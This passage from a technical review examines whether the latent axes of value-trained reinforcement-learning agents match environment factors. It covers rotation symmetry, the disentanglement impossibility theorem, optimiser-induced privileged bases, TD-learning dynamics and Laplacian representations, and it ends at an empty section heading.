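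With only two axes, chance alignment with the factors is also fairly common. If $\theta$ is equally likely to take any value, it falls within 10° of a perfect match 22% of the time, counting matches with the axes swapped or reversed. In those cases each factor has an axis that scores at least 0.97. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the better of the two axes scores 0.82. One well-aligned Acrobot plot would therefore be weak evidence that training tends to align axes with factors. Chance alignment is much less likely in larger bottlenecks. With 18 uncorrelated axes of equal variance, the best single axis for a linearly decodable factor would score only about 0.26 on average.

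### Curved changes of coordinates

A head with hidden layers can undo more than a rotation. Let $g$ be any smooth map of the latent space that has a smooth inverse. Replace $h$ with $g(h)$, and replace the head $H$ with one that applies $g^{-1}$ before doing what it did before. The output is

$$H\big(g^{-1}(g(h))\big) = H(h),$$

so the loss is again unchanged. For example, $g$ could turn each point about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, so that a straight line through the centre becomes a spiral. If the horizontal axis carried the shoulder angle before this twist, afterwards no weighted sum of the axes would recover it over the whole plane. A curved function of the two axes still would, so the factor has become nonlinearly decodable.

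The plot stays smooth under the change of coordinates $g$. Suppose estimated value changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the old coordinates, and $g^{-1}$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. Then value changes by at most $KL$ per unit of distance in the new ones. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $M$, the latent state's steps during an episode become at most $M$ times longer. These constants are finite over the bounded region that the visited states occupy. A band may become longer or more bent, but its colours still change gradually. Smoothness survives every one of these changes of coordinates, including simple rotations that can remove the meaning of an individual axis, so a smooth value manifold is little evidence about its axes.

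However, an invertible change of coordinates cannot remove a factor. The argument is about how the latent space arranges the information it holds, so it can't be used to determine whether an Acrobot agent's encoder has kept the elbow angle at all.

The case for curved maps is also weaker than the case for rotations. A curved map leaves the loss unchanged only if the head can compute $g^{-1}$. A purely linear head can undo only linear maps, and a small network may be able to undo a gentle bend but not a tight spiral. Even when the loss is unchanged, the original and transformed agents do not generally follow corresponding paths under gradient descent, so training could favour some curved versions over others.

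### An impossibility theorem for generative models

Researchers who train networks to model images face the same difficulty. They call a latent space disentangled when separate axes correspond to separate factors in the images, such as an object's position and the lighting. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that learning such a space from images alone is impossible without further assumptions about the data and the learning method.

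The theorem assumes $d > 1$ independent factors with joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Under this assumption, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though every output of $f$ depends on every factor ($\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere, for all $i$ and $j$).

The proof builds these maps explicitly:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
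2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The factors now form a perfectly round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud with a matrix that has no zero entries. A round cloud has the same distribution after rotation, but each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, one coordinate at a time, to restore the original distributions.

With two factors and a 45° rotation, a case at the 90th percentile of both gets a value of 1.28 for each factor in step 2. The rotation turns these values into 1.81 and 0, which are at the 96.5th and 50th percentiles of the new coordinates.

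Two processes can generate the same images with the same probabilities, one from $z$ and the other from $f(z)$. A latent space disentangled with respect to $z$ must be entangled with respect to $f(z)$. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which set of factors is the real one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that more data doesn't help.

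The same researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to produce disentangled axes. According to the commentary, the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in the models' scores. Random seeds and tuning made a large difference, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. These results don't follow from the theorem, since the methods or the data might have favoured the right axes, but in these experiments they did not do so reliably.

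In value learning, a change of latent coordinates still leaves the training objective unchanged if the rest of the network can undo it, so the reparameterisation argument carries over. The theorem itself does not, because it concerns processes that generate observations from independent factors. An ordinary value-trained agent doesn't model how its observations arise, and its training data also include rewards and the order of events. The factors are also rarely independent along its trajectories. For example, an Acrobot arm moves fastest in some positions and slowest in others.

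Value learning leaves even more freedom in one respect, because the maps in the theorem must preserve the distribution of the factors, whereas ordinary value training imposes no condition on the distribution of $h$. Extra assumptions can remove much of this freedom in both settings. The details of the training procedure might also remove some of it, which is the most serious objection to the rotation argument.

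### What breaks the symmetry

Most deep networks are trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and scales the weight's step by the first divided by the square root of the second. The length of the overall step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, $\eta$. If the gradient points along one weight, the step has length $\eta$. Rotating the coordinates by 45° gives the same gradient two equal components, so both weights move by $\eta$ and the step is 41% longer. Todorov and Sabatelli's proof assumes plain gradient descent, but they list Adam as the optimiser for their Meta-World agents.

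When Maes and colleagues ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates for all of a network's weights, training slowed by 16% for a small language model and 96% for an image transformer. It barely slowed for ResNet-50, an older type of image network.

The best evidence that such effects create preferred axes comes from language models. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. These operations are linear, so by the rotation argument no coordinate of the stream should stand out. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model sometimes took extreme values. They ruled out rounding errors as the main cause and suspected Adam.

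The usual measure of this effect is kurtosis, which is about 3 when the coordinates of a vector look like draws from a normal distribution and much higher when a few of them dominate. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal value, and with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum it stayed at about the normal value. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more combinations on a 130-million-parameter model with a modified attention mechanism:

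| Optimiser | Normalisation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | One scale for all coordinates | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (also adjusts each weight's step size) | One scale for all coordinates | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | One scale for all coordinates | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | One scale for all coordinates | 3.2 |
| Adam in randomly rotated coordinates | One scale for all coordinates | 3.0 |
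| Adam in randomly rotated coordinates | A separate scale for each coordinate | 380.9 |
| Adam in randomly rotated coordinates | LayerNorm | 188.4 |

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale to each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues ruled it out as the cause of the extreme values, which remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. Adam can produce preferred axes without LayerNorm, but the last rows of the table suggest that normalisation with separate scales can also produce them when Adam works in rotated coordinates.

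Activation functions also break the symmetry when they act on each coordinate separately. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) explain that a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves only reorderings and positive rescalings of the coordinates as symmetries. The definition of "axis-aligned" already allows both. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the effect on small image autoencoders, using activation functions he designed to act along directions other than the usual axes. He trained the autoencoders with plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, so that the activation function would be the only source of preferred directions. After training, the latent states clustered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the usual axes.

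### How much of this reaches the bottleneck

These effects matter here only if they distinguish one axis of $h$ from another, and the design of the bottleneck prevents most of them from doing so. A ReLU inside the head acts on $Uh$, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the ReLU does not favour any latent axis.

Much of Adam's effect also preserves the rotational symmetry. Replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $U$ with $UR$ leaves the gradient of every encoder weight unchanged, so Adam makes the same encoder updates. The symmetry breaks only in the head's first matrix, where Adam's update of $UR$ is not a rotated copy of its update of $U$. A rotation there mixes only weights that feed into the same unit, and when Maes and colleagues rotated weights within such groups, Adam's training didn't slow significantly. They measured training speed in transformers, not the orientation of a latent space, so the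 evidence is indirect, but it suggests that Adam only weakly influences the axes of the Acrobot plots. The same reasoning would not apply to a bottleneck with a trainable projection.

An optimiser could also avoid the problem altogether. Muon, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares with Adam, rescales a gradient matrix along its singular directions instead of weight by weight. Those directions rotate with the coordinates, so rotating $U$ would only rotate Muon's update.

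The Atari agents are a clearer exception, because Todorov and Sabatelli applied LayerNorm directly after the projection. Subtracting the mean removes the direction of the latent space along which all coordinates rise together. The formula fixes this direction before training, whatever the game. The effect is drastic in a very small bottleneck. If LayerNorm acts on the $k$ numbers alone, two numbers become 1 and −1 in some order, apart from a tiny stabilising constant and the learned scales, so the head receives little more than which number was larger. With $k = 1$, the single number always becomes 0, which would explain why that setting fell short on Double Dunk.

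Kurtosis can't settle the matter for Acrobot. Any two different numbers have a kurtosis of exactly 1, whatever they represent.

### Preferred axes and meaningful axes

Even a strongly preferred axis need not match a factor. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The extreme values disappeared from the stream, yet the models performed essentially as well as those trained without the rotations. The preferred axes were a side effect of training and were not necessary for performance. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were extreme for every input they tried, and hypothesise that these coordinates match no meaningful feature of the text. A coordinate that is always large can hardly track a feature that changes from one sentence to the next.

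Researchers disagree about whether the extreme values are useful. *S2D* (2026) treats them as artefacts of optimisation, while *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help the network rescale its other activity. The extreme values do not represent a factor that a person would name in either account.

Some preferred axes seem to be meaningful. Bird found individual directions in his autoencoders that responded to recognisable categories of image, and Caples and Neuhaus mention early, unpublished evidence that learned features line up with the extreme coordinates. So breaking the symmetry makes aligned axes possible, and perhaps more likely in some networks. But Adam's step sizes contain no information about which combinations of variables a person would call a joint angle. If an axis matches one, the match must come from the task, the inputs or the rest of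 the network.

Preferred axes also don't seem to give separately trained networks the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared small transformers trained with a variant of Adam, as well as nine separately trained copies of a 70-million-parameter language model. A dictionary of features fitted to one network described another network's activity worse than a constant guess. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two, the dictionary worked almost as well as it did on its original network.

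McCann concludes that the networks differ by an essentially random rotation, partly because the fitted matrices are as far from the identity as random rotations would be. But a random reshuffling of the axes would be about equally far from the identity, and its eigenvalues, which he also examined, would be spread almost as evenly. The distance test therefore doesn't rule out that the networks differ only by a reshuffling, in which case they could all have axis-aligned factors in different orders.

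The orientation may change even within one training run. Jeong and colleagues studied a 16-layer network without activation functions, in which the loss is exactly flat along a large family of coordinate changes. Plain gradients have no component in those directions, but 38% to 86% of the length of Adam's updates lay along them. McCann reports that rotations account for differences between checkpoints of a single run. An Acrobot plot might therefore keep rotating after the agent's score levels off, and the angle between an axis and a factor would then depend partly on when training stopped.

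## Theory: why the latent space is smooth, and which coordinates value learning favours

Rotating the latent space preserves its smoothness, but that doesn't explain why the space is smooth. Most of the smoothness comes from the head, and an agent would have it even if its axes represented nothing a person could name. A more informative question is which facts about a state an agent must keep to estimate value, and in small tasks we can work that out by hand.

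### Smoothness from the head

In the Classic Control agents of Todorov and Sabatelli, the head has no hidden layers, so the estimated value of each action is a linear function of the latent state, $Q(h,a) = u_a^\top h + b_a$. The estimated value of a situation, $V(h)$, is the largest of these numbers. For any two latent states,

$$|V(h_1) - V(h_2)| \le \max_a \|u_a\| \,\|h_1 - h_2\|.$$

If the longest weight vector $u_a$ has length 5, two dots 0.1 apart in the plot can differ in estimated value by at most 0.5. The inequality holds for random weights before training and for an agent that never learns to swing the arm. A similar inequality holds for heads with hidden layers. Its constant is the product of the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices, because activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never stretch distances.

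A linear head also guarantees that each action region is convex with straight edges, because the agent prefers a given torque wherever that torque's linear function exceeds the other two.

The size of the constant is not guaranteed, so the gentle gradients in the published plots do say something about the trained weights.

The inequality also means that the encoder must keep states with different values a minimum distance apart. With a constant of 5, the two Acrobot states with values of −9.6 and −63.4 must lie at least 10.8 apart in the latent space. If two states have the same value for every action, the encoder can map them to the same point without raising the loss, even if they look completely different to a person.

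### As many axes as outputs

Todorov and Sabatelli prove that a bottleneck of size $k$ can exactly represent the optimal values if those values are a linear function of the encoder's features, $V^\star(s) = \Theta\varphi(s)$, and $k$ is at least the rank of $\Theta$. The matrix $\Theta$ has one row for each output, so its rank never exceeds the number of outputs. The linearity assumption is also easy to satisfy if the encoder is expressive enough, because the encoder can compute the optimal values itself, and the head then only has to output them.

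In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Each of the two actions has one Q-value, so two latent axes are enough, whatever the physics. This would be true even if the cart carried a chain of five poles, provided the encoder could compute both Q-values.

The same reasoning may explain why one axis fails. As a single number $h$ varies, a linear head can only move the pair $(Q_{\text{left}}, Q_{\text{right}})$ along a straight line. CartPole is symmetric, so a situation and its mirror image have the same two values in swapped order. The two values have a constant sum along a line through both $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$, so the average of the two estimates could never change, however close the pole was to falling.

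Two axes were also enough for Acrobot, even though it has three Q-values. Perhaps the Q-value of applying no torque is usually about halfway between those of the two opposite torques, in which case it follows from the other two.

The output count also fits the results for the simulated robots. Their agents output one number per torque plus one value, which makes 3 outputs for Reacher, 7 for HalfCheetah, 8 for Pusher and 18 for Humanoid. For all four, the listed bottleneck that fell short of full performance is smaller than this count, and the one that recovered it is at least as large. These heads have hidden layers, so they might need fewer axes than outputs, but nothing in the published sizes suggests this.

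The argument fails on Atari. In the usual setup, Phoenix has eight actions, and Q\*bert and Name This Game have six each, so a bottleneck of eight should be enough for all three games. It was not enough for any of them. LayerNorm explains at most part of this. It removes the mean and overall scale of the eight numbers, which leaves six degrees of freedom. That is too few for Phoenix's eight action values but enough for the six in each of the other games.

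The proposition shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. With a bottleneck of eight numbers, the encoder has to compute nearly finished values and keep revising them as its targets move, whereas with 128 the head can combine many partial results. The details of training do seem to matter in Phoenix. When Todorov and Sabatelli made the projection trainable, performance at large $k$ could collapse, while a fixed projection of the same size, which can represent the same functions, stayed reliable.

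This weakens one of the paper's inferences. Todorov and Sabatelli treat recovery at small $k$ as a test of whether learned values have a low-rank linear structure, although they acknowledge other possible explanations. Once $k$ reaches the number of outputs, an expressive encoder can make recovery possible on any task. Recovery below that number is better evidence of low-rank structure. Battle Zone has 18 actions and recovered with a bottleneck of eight, so its action values probably depend on one another.

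The simplest two-dimensional solution for CartPole puts one Q-value on each axis. Rotating the plane by 45° gives axes proportional to the average of the two values and their difference. A person could describe any of these axes, but none of them is the position of the cart or the angle of the pole.

### What two axes cannot keep

CartPole's true state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If these four variables vary independently, a continuous encoder with two outputs cannot preserve them all, as with Acrobot's four.

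A small change $\delta s$ in the state moves the latent state by about $J\,\delta s$, where $J$ is a matrix with two rows and four columns. Such a matrix maps at least two independent directions of change to zero, so the state can shift slightly in those directions while the latent state, to a first approximation, stays the same.

Even a nonlinear encoder, if it is continuous and has a two-dimensional latent space, must map some different states to the same point. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a standard result in topology, which implies that every continuous map from the surface of a three-dimensional ball to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. The small changes to three variables of any CartPole state, such as the cart's position, its velocity and the pole's angle, can be treated as points in such a ball. Two opposite changes on the ball's surface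 therefore produce identical latent states.

A trained agent may not visit a full four-dimensional range of states, though. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2023), in *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, proved that under certain conditions the reachable states form a manifold of dimension at most $d_a + 1$, where $d_a$ is the number of action dimensions. The later *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* also models how training changes the policy, and arrives at

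$$m \le 2d_a + 1.$$

The bound comes from counting the directions in which the state can move over a short time. The actions push the state directly in $d_a$ directions, second-order effects of those pushes add at most $d_a$ more, and the system's own drift adds one. The result is local and approximate. States concentrate near the manifold, with an additional error that grows as the cube of the time span. The result also assumes that actions enter the equations of motion linearly and that the learner has access to the true gradients of $Q$. The estimated dimension of the states visited by trained agents was below $2d_a + 1$ on all four simulated robots tested.

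They also tried a linear system with one action variable and 3 to 10 state variables. A controller free to choose any sequence of actions can drive this system to any state. But in short runs under randomly drawn neural policies, the estimated dimension of the visited states never exceeded 3.

A version of CartPole with a continuous force would have $d_a = 1$ and a bound of 3, which is still more dimensions than two axes can hold in general. The dimension of a manifold also doesn't directly give the number of axes needed to plot it without overlaps, since a circle is one-dimensional but needs two. Reacher, HalfCheetah and Pusher each recovered at a bottleneck size one larger than $2d_a + 1$. But this may only reflect which sizes Todorov and Sabatelli chose to list, and Humanoid recovered at 18, below its bound of 35.

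### A grid in which value hides a coordinate

Counting shows that an encoder must lose something. A small grid shows what value learning allows it to lose.

Let an agent move left, right, up or down on a 5×5 grid with coordinates $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 4. Arriving at the goal in the corner $(0,0)$ earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The shortest route from $(x,y)$ takes $x+y$ steps, so for every cell except the goal

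$$V^\star(x,y) = 0.9^{\,x+y-1}.$$

The optimal action values for a cell in the interior, where $x$ and $y$ are both between 1 and 3, are

$$Q^\star(\text{left}) = Q^\star(\text{down}) = 0.9^{\,x+y-1}, \qquad Q^\star(\text{right}) = Q^\star(\text{up}) = 0.9^{\,x+y+1}.$$

The cells $(1,3)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$ all have $x+y=4$. In each, moving left or down has value 0.729 and moving right or up has value 0.590. An agent trained on these values can therefore fit them without telling the three cells apart.

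The single coordinate $x+y$ is therefore enough to determine $V^\star$ across the grid and all four action values in the interior. The edges require slightly more information, because a move into a wall leaves the agent in place and is worth $0.9^{\,x+y}$. To avoid wasting moves, the agent must detect when it has reached a wall.

Suppose the latent state is exactly $x+y$. Over all 25 cells, $x$ and $y$ are independent and each has variance 2. The latent axis then predicts $x$ with a score of

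$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,x+y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)\,\mathrm{Var}(x+y)} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.5,$$

and the same holds for $y$. Two retained factors get the same scores after a 45° rotation, but here there is no second axis from which to recover them. A curved probe does no better than a straight one, because the average $x$ among cells with a given $x+y$ is always half the sum. The difference $x-y$ has vanished completely. By the strict definition, both coordinates are absent, although half the variance of each can still be predicted.

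The single axis is just the number of steps to the goal, but the plot would still look good. This is because value changes by at most 0.1 from one step to the next, and every successful episode moves steadily from low value to high.

Adding a goal changes what the agent has to keep. Suppose it must also predict the value of reaching the corner $(4,0)$, which is $d_2 = 4 - x + y$ steps away. A latent state that carries $d_2$ along with $d_1 = x+y$ contains both coordinates:

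$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2 + 4), \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2 - 4).$$

The coordinates are now linearly decodable, but neither latent axis is $x$ or $y$. More prediction targets can force an agent to encode more information without favouring a representation that puts each factor on its own axis.

### What temporal-difference learning settles on

The grid example starts from the correct values, whereas an agent has to learn them. Most value-based agents use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the predicted value of each state towards a target: the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The targets depend on the agent's own estimates, so they change together with the latent space.

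*Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) analyses a simple version of this process. A table $\Phi$ holds the latent states, with one row per state and one column per latent axis, and the predicted values are $V = \Phi w$. TD learning updates both $\Phi$ and $w$. The policy stays fixed, and $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under that policy.

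With a single reward, their condition for learning to stop is very weak. It holds if either the reward gives the features no signal or the true value function is a weighted sum of the columns of $\Phi$. Once one combination of axes gives the value, the remaining axes are unconstrained. On the 5×5 grid, a second column could hold $x-y$, an unrelated pattern or random numbers.

To get a more definite answer, Tang and Munos make stronger assumptions:

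- The matrix $P$ is symmetric, so that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back.
- The agent predicts values for many reward functions at once, and the reward matrix satisfies $RR^\top = I$. One way to satisfy this is to have a separate reward for each state.
- The weights $w$ adapt so quickly that they are always at the best TD solution for the current features.

Under these assumptions, the columns of $\Phi$ keep their lengths and the angles between them throughout training, so the representation cannot collapse onto a single direction. A full-rank table is then a resting point exactly when its columns span an invariant subspace of $P$. This means that the expected features at the next step are weighted sums of the current features:

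$$P\Phi = \Phi M \quad \text{for some } k \times k \text{ matrix } M.$$

Such a subspace is useful because the agent can predict its future features from the present ones. But replacing $\Phi$ with $\Phi R$, where $R$ is a rotation of the latent axes, leaves the span unchanged, so TD learning converges to a subspace but does not determine its basis.

An ordinary agent has one reward, which can't satisfy $RR^\top = I$ when there is more than one state. Random rewards approach the condition as their number grows. In simulations with 30 states and two latent axes, about eight random rewards captured most of the structure the theory predicts. Adding random rewards to DQN on 15 Atari games helped only marginally. Raising the head's learning rate, which brings practice closer to the third assumption, usually made DQN worse, so the analysis describes an idealised learner.

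### A representation that never stops turning

Asymmetric transitions can remove even the fixed subspace. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that predicts how often it will visit each state in the future, with nearer visits counting for more. This is equivalent to having one reward per state. When $P$ has a full set of real eigenvectors, they prove that every invariant subspace is unstable under this training except those built from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the patterns that fade most slowly from one step to the next.

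Their counterexample has only three states, which the agent visits in a fixed cycle:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The most persistent pattern is the constant one, $(1,1,1)$, which $P$ leaves unchanged. A two-axis representation can hold this and one more pattern. If the second is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which singles out the first state, applying $P$ once gives $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 1)$, which singles out the third state and is not a weighted sum of the two original patterns. The same happens with any other second pattern, because $P$ rotates the whole plane of patterns whose entries sum to zero by 120°. No two-dimensional invariant subspace therefore contains the constant pattern, and the learned representation never stops rotating.

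Here the subspace itself turns, rather than the latent axes rotating within a fixed subspace, so over time the representation changes which distinctions between states it preserves best. Le Lan and colleagues prove that these successive representations are, on average over random rewards, equally good for learning a value function. For any one reward, we still expect some to be better than others.

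Cycles aren't unusual in reinforcement learning. For example, an Acrobot arm swinging back and forth to gain height follows a roughly cyclic path. We don't know whether the agent's latent space turns this way. The analysis assumes that the agent updates each state's features separately, as in a table, but a neural network's update for one state also changes the features of others.

### Later results for neural networks

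*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with a neural network. Its agents have one hidden layer of ReLU units and take a single gradient step each time the targets change, as practical agents do. But the tasks are artificial. Observations are points on a sphere, and rewards and transitions depend on a few hidden quadratic features, each of the form $x^\top E_i x$.

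In these tasks the average TD target for action $a$ always has the form

$$c_a + x^\top C_a x,$$

where $C_a$ is a weighted sum of the matrices $E_i$. Li and colleagues prove that the first informative update makes the network's hidden features more aligned with this quadratic signal. The quadratic part of the network's response is $2(d+1)$ times larger than if only the head had learned, where $d$ is the number of observed variables. They also show that inaccurate value estimates for later stages of an episode can already teach useful features to earlier ones.

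The network learns the combination $C_a$, whose weights depend on the reward and the estimated values of later states. If two hidden features always affect value together, one combination is enough to predict value. Rotating all the $E_i$ together and adjusting the other matrices to match also leaves the task unchanged. So the theorem shows that value training can find relevant features in a real network, but it gives no reason to expect each $E_i$ to lie on its own axis.

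### Coordinates from the Laplacian

Some researchers learn the persistent patterns deliberately, without any reward. They treat the states as points in a graph, with an edge wherever the agent can move from one state to another. If $A$ is the matrix of edges and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that counts the edges at each state, the graph Laplacian is $L = D - A$. For a pattern $u$ that assigns one number to each state,

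$$u^\top L u = \sum_{\text{edges } (s,s')} \big(u[s] - u[s']\big)^2.$$

The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are therefore the patterns that change least between neighbouring states. A Laplacian representation uses a few of them as latent axes, usually leaving out the constant pattern. Because it selects its axes for smoothness, it is a good test of whether smooth coordinates are also meaningful.

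The Laplacian $L$ is also closely related to TD learning. If an agent on a rectangular grid moves in a random direction at each step and stays put when it hits a wall, its transition matrix is $P = I - L/4$. The most persistent patterns of $P$ are the smoothest patterns of $L$, so the TD analysis and the Laplacian give the same subspace.

On a single row of $n$ cells, the eigenvectors are cosine waves,

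$$u_j(x) = \cos\frac{\pi j\,(x+\frac12)}{n}, \qquad \lambda_j = 2 - 2\cos\frac{\pi j}{n}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, n-1.$$

On a rectangle, each pattern is a wave in $x$ multiplied by a wave in $y$, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the two waves' eigenvalues. The smoothest non-constant patterns are as follows.

| Grid | Smoothest | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | Wave in $x$ (0.098), tied with wave in $y$ | Wave in $y$ (0.098), tied with wave in $x$ | Product of the two waves (0.196) |
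| 10×8 | Wave in $x$ (0.098) | Wave in $y$ (0.152) | Product of the two waves (0.250) |
| 20×8 | Wave in $x$ (0.025) | Second harmonic in $x$ (0.098) | Wave in $y$ (0.152) |

The 10×8 grid is the favourable case. The first wave in $x$ falls steadily from one end of the grid to the other, so each value corresponds to exactly one column, and a linear fit to it predicts $x$ with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The next axis does the same for $y$. Both coordinates are therefore axis-aligned, although the method received no coordinate labels.

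On the 10×10 grid the two waves have the same eigenvalue because the sides are equal in length, so any rotation of the pair is an equally valid set of eigenvectors of $L$. A 45° rotation gives the sum and the difference of the two waves, each with an $R^2$ of only about 0.49 with $x$.

On the 20×8 grid the eigenvalues are distinct but the second axis is no help. Write $\theta = \pi(x+\frac12)/20$. The two smoothest patterns are $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, and since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, every cell lies on the parabola

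$$h_2 = 2h_1^2 - 1.$$

The 160 cells collapse to 20 points on this curve, one for each column of eight cells. The plot shows a thin, smooth, one-dimensional manifold that uses both axes fully, but both axes encode only $x$. The second axis has an $R^2$ of 0 with $x$ because the harmonic takes the same value at both ends of the grid, so a straight-line test would find no connection between this axis and either coordinate.

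Only the shape of the grid determines whether the second axis represents $y$. The harmonic comes before $y$ whenever the longer side is more than twice the shorter one.

### Objectives that fix the rotation

In a large task nobody can compute the eigenvectors directly, so researchers train a network to approximate them. The original objective, known as graph drawing, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i^\top L u_i$$

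while keeping the patterns $u_i$ at unit length and at right angles to one another. The sum doesn't change when the patterns rotate among themselves. On the 10×8 grid, the pair of waves costs 0.098 + 0.152 = 0.250 at every angle, so the objective leaves the axes as open as ordinary value training does.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, multiply the terms by decreasing weights. With weights of 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.348 with the $x$ wave first, 0.375 with the pair turned by 45°, and 0.402 with the $y$ wave first. The sum is lowest when the smoothest pattern is on the most heavily weighted axis. Wang and colleagues prove that if all the relevant eigenvalues are different, the eigenvectors in order are the only solution, apart from their signs. On the 10×10 grid the sum is 0.294 at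 every angle, so the weights don't favour any angle.

They scored ten-axis representations by their average similarity to the true eigenvectors, where 1 is a perfect match. On a grid of connected rooms, the unweighted objective scored 0.239 and the weighted one 0.991. Across all six settings, the unweighted scores never exceeded 0.31, while the weighted scores were at least 0.96 in five and 0.779 in the sixth, a maze with continuous positions. Both objectives used the same kind of network and data, so this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of objective can determine the axes.

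In practice, though, the network can only meet the right-angle condition approximately, through a penalty. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) shows that gradient descent can then settle on rotated versions of the eigenvectors even when the weights decrease. The best penalty strength also varies between environments, and tuning it requires comparing the result with the true eigenvectors, which the method is supposed to find.

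Their alternative removes the rotations by making the penalty one-sided. When two learned patterns overlap, the penalty changes only the later one. The first pattern then becomes the smoothest possible, the second becomes the smoothest at right angles to the first, and so on. Additional multipliers enforce the right-angle condition exactly and also yield the eigenvalues. Gomez and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors in order are the only stable outcome, provided again that no eigenvalue repeats.

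The method closely approximated the eigenvectors on 11 of the 12 grids tested, with 60 random seeds per grid. The exception was GridRoomSym-4. Its name suggests a symmetric layout, which could produce repeated eigenvalues and leave some axes undetermined, but the cause of the poorer match is uncertain.

### Uses that need the axes and uses that do not

Whether fixing the rotation matters depends on the application. In one exploration method, each axis defines its own reward, and the agent learns to travel in the direction along which that axis changes. Rotating the axes therefore changes the behaviours the agent learns, which is one reason Wang and colleagues wanted to recover the exact eigenvectors.

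*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel et al., 2026) uses the space mainly for its distances. Its planner, ALPS, learns the eigenvectors with the one-sided method and divides each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The squared distance between two states is then approximately proportional to the number of steps a random walk would take to go from one to the other and back. ALPS groups nearby states into clusters, plans a route through the clusters, and then searches for actions that lead to the next cluster. It outperformed commonly used baselines that don't plan with a model on selected long-distance navigation and control tasks.

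ALPS needs the right eigenvectors for the rescaling, because each axis must be matched with its own eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue can be mixed without harm. After the rescaling, rotating the whole space would not change any distance or cluster, so the planner benefits from the geometry even if no axis is interpretable.

### Why exact eigenvectors still need not be factors

Computing the exact eigenvectors fixes the axes according to how slowly patterns change under a particular policy. On the 10×8 grid, these axes happened to match the coordinates for two reasons. The random walk treats horizontal and vertical movement separately, so its eigenvectors separate into waves in $x$ and waves in $y$. The grid is also close enough to square that each coordinate appears before the other's harmonics.

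Walls can remove the separation. In an environment with several rooms, the smoothest patterns tend to distinguish the rooms, since a random walk rarely passes through the doors. A person might well count "which room" as a factor, but it isn't the $x$ or $y$ that the programmer stored.

Even when the factors are independent, their order can leave one of them out of a small representation. If we add a lamp to the 10×8 grid that switches on or off with probability $p$ at each step, regardless of what the agent does, the lamp's pattern is an eigenvector of $I - P$ with eigenvalue $2p$. The waves in $x$ and $y$ have eigenvalues of 0.024 and 0.038. The lamp therefore comes first if $p$ is 0.01, but if $p$ is 0.1, seven patterns of position come before it, and a representation with seven or fewer axes doesn't encode whether the lamp is on.

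## Theory: conditions under which axes can be matched to environment factors

Ranking patterns by how slowly they change can determine the latent axes, but those axes may not match environment factors. To match them, a training method needs information that distinguishes the factors from one another. Several kinds of information are sufficient in theory, but ordinary value training uses almost none of them.

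### The target

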